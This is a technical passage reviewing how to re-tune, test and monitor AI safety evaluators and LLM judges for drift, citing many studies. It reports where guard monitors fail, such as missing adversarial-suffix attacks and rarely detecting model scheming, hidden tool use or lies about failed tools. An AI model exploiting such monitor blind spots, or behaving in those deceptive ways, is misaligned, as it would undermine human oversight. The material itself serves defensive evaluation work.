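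A joint head might also need fewer labels per metric. If a bank's vocabulary causes errors in all 20 heads, a joint adapter could learn that vocabulary from all 6,000 labels, while each separate adapter trains on only 300. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) reports a similar result on general language tasks, where a shared adapter trained on 50 to 100 examples per task did about as well as methods that used all the data. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) found that a single larger adapter could match multi-component designs with the same total number of parameters.

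Other results suggest that sharing makes little difference or does some harm. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compared single-task and joint fine-tuning for customer support on 13 models. With full fine-tuning on the company's internal tasks, the two methods scored within 2.5 points of each other for 12 models. The exception, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 64.5 with single-task training and 58.0 with joint training. On three of the models, joint LoRA scored 4 to 5 points below joint full fine-tuning, so an owner who moves from separate adapters to a joint one may need a larger adapter.

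The closest test on safety data separates training by language instead of by metric. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to moderate text in English and ten Indian languages, with one adapter for each language and a joint adapter for all 11. With general safety data, the joint adapter had a higher F1 on user prompts than the single-language adapters in 10 of the 11 languages, by an average of 0.9 points. When they added culturally specific examples and jailbreaks, the joint adapter was ahead in only 6 languages, by an average of 0.2 points.

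Even these small differences are uncertain. The Indian-language texts were mostly machine translations of the same material, so the joint adapter trained on many versions of each example. The paper also gives two average F1 scores, 0.880 and 0.846, for what appears to be the same joint model, and the gap between them is larger than the differences between joint and separate training. All the languages also shared one definition of "unsafe", whereas different metrics have different definitions.

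A prompted judge may need only a new prompt instead of either kind of re-tuning, but it costs more to run and may not follow a changed policy.

To settle the question, researchers could move an evaluator with, say, six metrics to a new domain and give each method the same labels. They would re-tune six separate adapters in some runs and train one joint adapter with the same total rank in others. Both methods would get the same learning-rate search and number of seeds, with the old heads and a prompted judge as baselines. The researchers would report every metric in both domains, because an average could hide one that had become much worse. They would then change the policy for a single metric and check whether the joint adapter's other scores changed.

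*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses this equal-rank design for 12 emotion labels. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for safety metrics after a change of domain, and Goel and colleagues list joint training as future work. Without that comparison, it is safer to re-tune each metric that failed its local test separately. A joint adapter is worth trying when most metrics failed together, for example after a move to a new language.

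### Checks before release

A re-tuned head can improve on the new examples and still be a worse evaluator. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) found that adapters don't always improve the ability they are named after, and recommends testing them on several tasks before deployment. The first test of a re-tuned safety head should compare it with the old head on the same items.

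Suppose both heads score 1,000 local test items. The new head is right on 45 that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 20 that the old one got right. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of items, the change in accuracy and its approximate 95% margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives a gain of 2.5 points, plus or minus 1.6. If the owner had tested the heads on two different samples, with accuracies of 88.5% and 91.0%, the margin would have been about 2.7 points, and the gain could have been chance. The owner should do the calculation separately for safe and unsafe items, because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

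The same method can test for forgetting on old-domain items. Failing to find a serious loss isn't enough here, because the owner wants evidence that there was none. Alderete and colleagues handle a similar problem by fixing a margin of 2 points in advance and calling two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. If, out of 100 old attacks, the new head catches two that the old head missed but misses three that the old head caught, the interval for the change in recall runs from about −5 to +3 points. That doesn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points, so the owner needs more old attacks. An owner who no longer serves the old domain can skip most of this test, but should keep the attacks that could appear in any domain.

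Another set should contain benign texts that look harmful. For a bank, these might be customers' questions about how a common fraud works or how to report a stolen card. Alderete and colleagues found that the share of benign OR-Bench prompts flagged had a standard deviation of 9 to 20 points across seeds, so the owner has to test the exact version that will go live. The tests should also include simple format changes. Putting the prompts in capitals lowered the balanced accuracy of the study's trained models by 8 to 23 points.

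The test needs enough benign items, and they need to be counted correctly. Bramhecha and colleagues report that their guard flagged none of the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark. However, their other percentages exactly match a test of 450 prompts in which only one was counted as safe. The standard XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The reported refusal rate of 58.44% would mean the guard flagged 263 of the 450 prompts. If they used the standard set, at least 63 of those must have been safe, since only 200 prompts are unsafe.

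The owner should also hold back one whole source of text, such as a customer or a support channel, from both training and validation. Goel and colleagues keep some of their data sources for testing only. A head that does well on familiar sources but badly on the held-back one has probably learned shortcuts, as Fomin's probes did.

After these tests, the new head can run on live traffic while the old head still makes the decisions. This trial reveals rare errors that a test set is too small to show. If a head wrongly flags one safe item in 1,000, a test with 900 safe items will probably produce one such error or none, but 100,000 safe live items will produce about 100.

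To compare the two heads in this trial, people need to label only the items on which the heads disagree, without knowing which head flagged each one. Suppose that, out of 100,000 items, the new head alone flags 300, of which 120 are unsafe, and the old head alone flags 200, of which 30 are unsafe. The new head then catches 90 more unsafe items and raises 10 more false alarms. This comparison leaves out unsafe items that both heads miss, so it doesn't replace the local test of recall.

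Finally, the owner needs a way to return to the previous version. The old adapter, its prompt template, its calibration constants and its threshold should be stored together, because the old threshold would be wrong for the new head's scores. An adapter the size of Alderete and colleagues' takes up only about 16 megabytes at 16 bits per number, so storage is not a problem. The owner should practise the switch once and decide before release what would trigger it, such as the flag rate doubling within a day or a known attack getting through.

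## Detecting drift without labels

Once a head is live, human labels arrive late or not at all, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for weeks. The owner still has all the texts the evaluator scores and can use them to track the flag rate, the distribution of scores, the embeddings (the backbone's vectors for the texts) and how often the evaluator disagrees with a second one. A change in any of these shows that something is different, but not whether the evaluator is still right.

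The flag rate is the easiest signal to monitor. An evaluator with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 6.7% of traffic that is 2% unsafe. If the unsafe share rises to 10%, the flag rate doubles to 13.5%. A failure of the evaluator can change the flag rate much less. If it stopped catching any unsafe items, the rate would fall only to 4.9%, because most of its flags were already false alarms. An owner would need about 1,400 items to detect that fall reliably, and might mistake it for a drop in unsafe traffic.

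### Comparing score distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares whole distributions of scores. Let $F(s)$ be the share of scores at or below $s$. The statistic is the largest gap between this share in a reference sample and in a recent window of traffic:

$$D = \sup_s \left|F_{\text{ref}}(s) - F_{\text{window}}(s)\right|$$

If 93% of the reference scores but only 80% of the recent ones are at or below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.13, so $D$ is at least 0.13. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested many ways of detecting shift in image data and reports that comparing a trained classifier's outputs worked best. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also credits that paper's combination of classifier outputs and KS tests with state-of-the-art results on images.

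A sliding-window monitor applies the statistic to live traffic:

1. Collect reference scores from a period when a labelled test showed that the evaluator worked, and keep them fixed.
2. Choose a window size, such as the latest 100 items.
3. Run the monitor on several stretches of ordinary traffic, record the largest $D$ in each, and set the alarm threshold near the top of those values.
4. For each new item, add its score to the window, drop the oldest score and recalculate $D$.
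5. Once the window is full, raise an alarm whenever $D$ exceeds the threshold.

Statistics textbooks give a critical value for a single test. For $n$ reference scores and a window of $m$, the 5% value is approximately

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

which is 0.149 for 500 reference scores and a window of 100. Suppose the unsafe share of traffic rises from 2% to 10% while the scores within each class stay the same. The gap at any score is then 0.08 times the gap between the safe and unsafe distributions, so it can't exceed 0.08. Chance variation adds to the measured gap, but even if the evaluator separated the classes perfectly, a window would pass 0.149 only about one time in five. A fivefold increase in unsafe traffic will usually go unnoticed.

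Counting flags works better here. If the normal flag rate is 6.7%, a window of 100 contains 12 or more flags by chance 3.6% of the time, compared with 71% of the time at a flag rate of 13.5%. The KS test is less sensitive to this change because it tests for differences anywhere in the distribution, although that also lets it detect changes that never cross the threshold. More data also helps. With 5,000 reference scores and a window of 1,000, the KS test's critical value falls to 0.047.

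The alarm threshold has to be higher than the single-test value because a sliding window repeats the test with every item. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, set thresholds using the method in step 3. In one comparison, the threshold was 0.187 with 500 reference scores and 0.292 with 100. The monitor with 500 reference scores detected a gradual rise to 30% shifted traffic in all 10 streams, while the monitor with 100 detected it in 4 of 10.

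### Comparing embeddings

Two very different texts can get the same score, so a change in traffic may leave the scores alone and still alter the embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors, commonly

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Owners often set $\sigma$ to the median distance between items. The squared MMD is then estimated by

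$$\bar{k}_{\text{ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{window}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\bar{k}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average similarity of two different items in the reference sample, $\bar{k}_{\text{window}}$ is the same average for the window, and $\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity of a reference item and a window item. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. With identical distributions it would be close to zero. To decide whether 0.12 is unusual, the owner can pool the items, shuffle them into two new groups many times and see how often chance produces a value that large.

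Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If it does better than guessing on held-out texts, the traffic has changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking at the texts this classifier most confidently calls new to see what has changed. They also point out that distributions shift constantly and that many of these shifts are harmless.

### A test on safety classifiers

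Leong tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder and the Text-Moderation encoder. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a different kind. Leong ran each classifier with every combination of five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream with no switch stayed quiet. Every one of the 800 streams eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the matching stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 items. It varied a lot by classifier and shift (these averages cover both window sizes):

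| Classifier | Paraphrased prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Long multi-turn prompts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

An owner who replaces one evaluator with another therefore can't assume that the old monitor settings will still suit it.

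The detection rate makes the monitor look better than it is, because the test was easy. All of the old prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the unsafe share jumped from zero to nearly 100%. Leong stresses that the study measures detection of changed scores, not lost accuracy. Even an evaluator that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would set off the alarm very quickly. Harmless changes also set it off. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long prompts, and the monitor still detected the switch.

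The reverse problem appeared when Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored these like ordinary safe prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, partly because 22 prompts fill only a small part of a window. Llama Guard still scored most of the 22 prompts as unsafe, yet its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs.

A second evaluator can reveal this kind of attack in individual prompts. Leong compared the two classifiers' scores on 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe, and the scores differed enough to flag 37 of them. Random suffixes of the same length caused that large a difference in only 6 of 49 cases.

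The DeBERTa monitor raised many more false alarms on mixed traffic than on the single source of harmless prompts Leong used to set its threshold. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, all supposedly benign. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. The experiment left out prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which removed 62% of the creative writing, so the mixture was tidier than the traffic an owner would see.

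A slow trickle of new content is also hard to catch. In a simulation, the KS monitor needed about 20% of traffic to be shifted before it detected the change in at least 80% of streams. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, managed this at 4%. For standardised scores $z_t$ it keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The constant $k$ stops ordinary variation from building up, while a small persistent increase accumulates. Detection at 4% took about 930 items. CUSUM may not be ready for real traffic, however. On the mixed prompts, one of Leong's runs had a false alarm rate close to 100% and another had 6.6%, and Leong could not reconcile them.

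In a smaller test, MMD on embeddings detected all 120 shifted streams, each in the first full window after the switch. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% across classifiers, each tested on only 30 windows. MMD is useful for detecting that something has changed, but it detected every shift equally fast, so it doesn't indicate which shifts matter.

### An automatic correction that failed

Leong also tried to use the alarm to correct the evaluator's decisions without new labels. The method was conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of possible labels chosen so that the right one is in the set 90% of the time. If the set doesn't contain exactly one label, the evaluator abstains. To adapt the method to new traffic, Leong gave each old labelled example a weight equal to the density ratio

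$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

so that old texts resembling the new traffic would count for more. A logistic regression on the embeddings estimated the ratio.

This failed for three of the four classifiers. The embeddings had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the regression separated old texts from new ones perfectly. Every old example looked completely unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the adaptation did almost nothing. Effective sample size, a standard check, would not have revealed the failure, because it is highest when all weights are equal. Here it was about 300 out of 300.

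Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets containing the right label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. These figures are weak evidence that an owner could rely on automatic correction, because Leong measured them only on the public jailbreaks, and because the old labelled examples were all safe and the new ones all harmful. Reweighting safe examples cannot show how the evaluator scores harmful ones.

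### Flagging unfamiliar items

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how much each item differs from the training data, rather than comparing windows of traffic. The system can then flag an item because it looks unsafe or unfamiliar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this idea. Existing guard models have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they haven't seen, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations. They then tested these models on seven kinds of failure that the set excluded.

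One of their detectors uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the words of a new one hard to predict. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $h$ is the conversation's activation vector and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of such vectors for safe training conversations. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where safe conversations hardly vary. The researchers added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's score and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. These are the shares of unsafe conversations caught with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

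| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
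| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The detectors helped most where the guard model already partly worked, and three kinds of failure still went almost undetected. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a lie about a failed tool call, which may be only a few words long, hardly changes it. The paper's own averages are higher (38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors) because they include the familiar kinds of harm. For missing tools with the Mahalanobis detector, the project's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives 17.4%, while the paper gives 2.7%. Even at 17.4%, the system misses more than four fifths of these lies.

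An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their scores were highly correlated. Disagreement between two evaluators is therefore unlikely to reveal much if they had the same training.

The gains also came with false positives that the 1% false positive rate doesn't include, since that rate applies only to familiar conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the other test sets. This fix is easy, but someone must first notice the problem and confirm that the texts are harmless. None of the unsafe test sets was a Swahili translation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained detector would also start to accept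 harmful Swahili conversations.

### False alarms across many metrics

An owner with one head per metric may want a monitor for each. If 20 independent monitors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Watching the flag rate, scores and embeddings separately for each metric would take 60 monitors, with a 45% chance of at least one false alarm if the monitors were independent. Real monitors aren't independent, because they all score the same traffic, so a harmless change such as a new customer could set off many at once. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is about ten a year for the 20 monitors.

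The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of monitors, so with 20 monitors and a joint limit of 1% a week, each monitor's limit is 0.05%. The correction is valid however the monitors are related, but it makes each one less sensitive. In the earlier example, dividing the 5% level by 20 would raise the critical KS distance from 0.149 to about 0.200. If all the heads share a frozen backbone, the owner can replace the separate embedding monitors with one that runs on the backbone without any adapter, and keep separate monitors only for flag rates and scores.

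### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Estimating accuracy itself would be more useful, but the same unlabelled data can fit very different accuracies. Suppose the flag rate rises from 6.7% to 13.5%. The unsafe share may have risen from 2% to 10% with the error rates unchanged, in which case accuracy is 94.5% and two thirds of the flags are correct. Or the unsafe share may still be 2%, and a new kind of harmless text may have raised the false positive rate to 11.9%. In that case, accuracy is 88.1% and only 13% of the flags are correct.

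Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled texts, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new texts without assumptions that determine how likely each label is for each text. One could assume that each text keeps its old label probabilities, or that only the base rate has changed. These two assumptions generally give different accuracy estimates, and the unlabelled data can't show which is right.

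A pure policy shift is the extreme case, because the texts don't change. When the bank in the earlier example forbids share tips, its evaluator flags 670 of 10,000 items both before and after the new rule, although recall falls from 90% to 29%. The scores and embeddings stay the same, and so does the rate of disagreement with any second evaluator that applies the old policy. A judge model prompted with the new policy might expose the problem, but only by supplying new labels, which may be wrong. Since a policy shift normally starts with somebody's decision, the surest way to catch it is to run a new labelled test whenever the policy changes.

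For other shifts, Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the probability that the evaluator gives to its chosen label (its confidence). Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of its labelled test items. The owner finds the confidence level that 5% of those items fall below, say 0.70. If 12% of new items fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

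On the labelled items, there are as many wrong answers above that level as right answers below it, so the two cancel out. The method assumes that they still cancel in the new traffic, but they won't if the evaluator becomes confidently wrong, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulated drift. For example, the method counts an attack with a score of 0.01 as a safe item that the evaluator has labelled correctly with 99% confidence.

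On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the estimates were wrong by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 points for average confidence and 16.7 points for the disagreement between two models trained on the same data. An error of 7.1 points is still too large to reveal failures on rare harms. On traffic that is 2% unsafe, an evaluator whose recall fell from 90% to zero would lose only 1.8 points of accuracy.

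## Detecting drift with labels and finding its cause

An owner needs human labels to check whether the evaluator is still right. One way to use them is to keep an anchor set, a fixed set of labelled items that the evaluator re-scores regularly. Because the items and their labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the evaluator. The other way is to label recent traffic, which shows whether the evaluator is still accurate on the texts it now receives.

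Anchors can't replace fresh labels. A head with frozen weights that a bank runs on its own computers gives the same 200 anchors the same scores every week. If customers start writing in a new language and recall falls from 90% to 40%, the anchor scores don't change. For such a head, anchors mainly check the software. The owner compares each score with a stored one, and any difference beyond rounding error means somebody has changed the weights, the prompt template or the number format. The owner needs statistics when a vendor hosts the evaluator and may replace it without notice, or when its scores vary from run to run.

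### Testing anchors without constant false alarms

A common way to monitor a hosted evaluator is to run a z-test on its latest anchor scores each time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that this method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses a betting process, which the owner can check after every anchor without raising the overall false alarm rate. After every few items of traffic, the evaluator re-scores one anchor chosen at random. If its score is $y$ and the human label is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the anchor gap is

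$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means that evaluator and human agree. Before monitoring starts, the owner records the average gap over the whole anchor set, $g_0$. An imaginary gambler then starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the gap has fallen below $g_0$. Each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier anchors. Another gambler bets in the opposite direction, with the sign reversed.

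Here is an invented example for a safety metric, where 1 means unsafe. The baseline $g_0$ is 0.5 and the bet stays at 1 for simplicity.

| Anchor | Human label | Evaluator's score | Gap | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.48 |

If the evaluator hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. With a gambler in each direction and an alarm at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. For $R$ metrics and a limit of $\alpha$ on that chance, the alarm level is $2R/\alpha$. If the wealth in the example kept growing at the same average rate, it would pass 20 after 23 anchors.

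### Deciding whether the judge or the product changed

Li designed the process for teams that use a language model to judge a product's quality. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become harsher. A separate main monitor tracks the scores on live traffic. Under Li's rule, teams attribute the fall to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm or within a set number of items after it. If only the main alarm has gone off by then, they attribute the fall to the product.

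Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, using real scores from Gemini models and introducing a change after item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the anchor alarm went off in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the change. A separate comparison with the same settings gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the alarm detected 4 of 60 changes.

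The rule never attributed this version change to the product, but this was a weak test because the new judge was slightly more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. Li therefore also gave the old judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores and could set off both alarms. The verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs when the rule waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm, and in 91 when it waited up to 50. In half of these runs the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as correct there, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. An owner who gets this verdict therefore still has to check the product.

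The betting process raised a false alarm on 2 of 60 unchanged streams, a convincing improvement on the repeated z-test. However, the data were ratings of chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness, not safety labels. In a repeat of the experiment with ratings of summaries, the process detected 50 of 60 version changes and the rule correctly attributed all 120 prompt changes. For a safety evaluator, the anchor alarm can likewise separate a change in the evaluator from other changes, but it can't distinguish between new texts, more attacks and a new policy.

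### What the average gap can hide

The betting process tests only the average gap. Suppose half the anchors are unsafe, and an update lowers their scores by 0.2 and raises the safe anchors' scores by 0.2. The evaluator is now worse at separating the two groups, but the average gap is the same, so the update shouldn't trigger the alarm. Running the process separately on safe and unsafe anchors solves this, but requires raising the alarm level from 20 to 40. Comparing each anchor's score with its own earlier score should also help, because anchors differ a lot from one another.

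Real updates can cancel out in this way. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals, using 48 anchors and a wider pool of at least 220 other proposals. A positive shift means that the new version is stricter, measured in standard deviations of the scores:

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Main problem |
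|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | Scores moved |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | Ranking changed |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 93% of pool scores identical |

The new Gemma version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average on the pool hardly moved. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal but gave nearly every proposal the same score. An owner who checked only the average would have concluded that the Mistral version had become lenient and tried to recalibrate it, but recalibration can't recover differences between proposals that the scores no longer reflect.

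Zhang and Yang propose three checks, made in order, which take about 200 calls to the judges. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, the new version shouldn't be used. If the ranking differs more between versions than between two runs of one version, the owner should keep the old version or re-score everything. If only the level of the scores has moved, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the cutoffs after seeing much of the data, but applied them unchanged to two further version changes. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the result of the checks was to recalibrate, which reduced disagreement about which proposals passed from 33% to 19% on the wider pool.

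The shift on anchors is at best a rough guide to the shift on the pool. It was larger than the pool's shift for Gemma and smaller for GPT, where the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The anchors and pool were research proposals, but the same three questions make sense for a safety evaluator, with safe and unsafe anchors in place of good and flawed ones.

### Relabelling fresh traffic every week

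Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a routine at Netflix for checking judges that approve short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Each week the team samples about 300 explanations, divided among those the judge passed at once, passed after revision and rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people label each one, and the majority label counts as correct. The team then scores the judge and each person against the majority, and raises an alarm if

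$$M(\text{judge}) < \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

where $M$ is a performance measure such as the share of bad explanations caught. If three raters catch 95%, 93% and 91%, the judge has to catch at least 89%.

The limit adjusts to the difficulty of the week's sample, since hard items usually make raters disagree more. However, a standard deviation from three raters is unstable. If the third rater performs poorly one week and catches 70%, the limit falls from 89% to 58%. Each rater also helps decide the majority label, which favours the raters over the judge.

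An alarm should lead to re-tuning, but none went off during the five-week trial, so the team has tested re-tuning only offline. In their weekly reading, reviewers still found recurring problems that none of the measures showed, such as comparisons of two stand-up specials from very different cultural contexts, and rewrote the labelling guidelines to cover them. The judge's instructions come from the same guidelines, so one revision can update both the human standard and the judge.

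### Why rare harms need more than a weekly sample

If 2% of traffic is unsafe, a weekly random sample of 300 items contains about six unsafe ones. An evaluator that catches five of the six has a measured recall of 83%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. Suppose the owner raises an alarm whenever the evaluator catches fewer than five. If recall is still 90%, there will be a false alarm in 11% of weeks, so at least one within the year is almost certain. If recall has fallen to 60%, the evaluator will still catch five or six in 23% of weeks, and the owner will miss the drop in those weeks.

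Sampling by score band finds more unsafe items for the same work. The owner can also accumulate evidence from week to week in a running score. If the evaluator normally misses 10% of unsafe items, the score can start at 1 and be multiplied by 2.8 for every miss and by 0.8 for every catch. While the miss rate stays at 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 and raises a false alarm is at most 5%. If the miss rate rises to 40%, the score takes about 11 unsafe items, or two weeks, to reach 20. If it rises to only 20%, the score takes about 110 items, or four months. These figures assume a random sample. In a score-band sample, each miss has to be weighted by its band.

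Some published tests average errors over the whole monitoring period. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which calculates a lower limit for the average error on labelled traffic so far and compares it with the original error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses a running average. After a long period of good performance, such an average responds slowly to a recent failure. If the error rate jumps to 15% after 50 weeks at 5%, the average takes another 13 weeks to reach 7%. Restarting the average periodically avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

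### When recalibration makes things worse

An owner can adjust an evaluator as soon as drift is found or on a fixed schedule. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared these policies for prompted judges that rate bias in shop chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and in the drift experiments the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. Software rewrote the judge's prompt from recent errors, either at six fixed points or whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns passed a limit.

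The most responsive setting did best, reducing the average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points with one rewriting method and from 0.59 to 0.49 with another. But it also rewrote the prompt most often, so some of the gain may come from extra rewriting rather than better timing. Kleinkop and colleagues tested the error trigger on only one kind of stream and one judge.

Rewriting on the fixed schedule sometimes did serious damage. These are the median errors for the worst case, a GPT judge whose scoring instructions the software kept revising:

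| Period | Error | Compared with never changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| Just after the shift | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| After the next revision | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| After the last revision | 0.44 | 36% lower |

The prompt was already bad, and the revision after the shift made it worse, probably because the software learned from recent turns but chose the best candidate prompt using older turns, all from before the shift. By the last revision, half of the turns used for choosing came from after the shift, and the error fell. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too specialised to earlier feedback, but they didn't test this. Another method, which also selected examples to include in the prompt, performed better than the unchanged prompt throughout the same streams.

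The lesson also applies to trained heads. The items used to choose a new version have to include some from after the change, and owners should compare that version with both the current head and the original. The error trigger doesn't work for rare harms. If 2% of items are unsafe, a random sample of twenty contains an unsafe one less than half the time, so the trigger would respond almost entirely to false alarms. The software in the experiment also had immediate, accurate human ratings for every turn, which few owners have.

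### How well a full repair loop works

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a loop that detects drift and corrects for it on a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. They attached small probes that estimate whether each verdict is wrong and reverse those that probably are. They then mixed a new category of harm into the traffic until a monitor raised an alarm. After each alarm, the loop used 300 labels to update the probes and tested the result on 300 others. It accepted the update if recall had fallen no more than five points from its original level and the share of safe items blocked had risen no more than five. After four failed attempts, the loop flagged the classifier for fine-tuning.

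The loop repaired 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels. An episode counted as repaired only because an update passed the test. The update raised recall in just 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points, so some episodes may have needed little repair. The recall measurements had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. A standard error that small requires dozens of unsafe items among the 300, and with only six it would be about 16 points. A language model supplied the labels, so the study doesn't include human labelling time.

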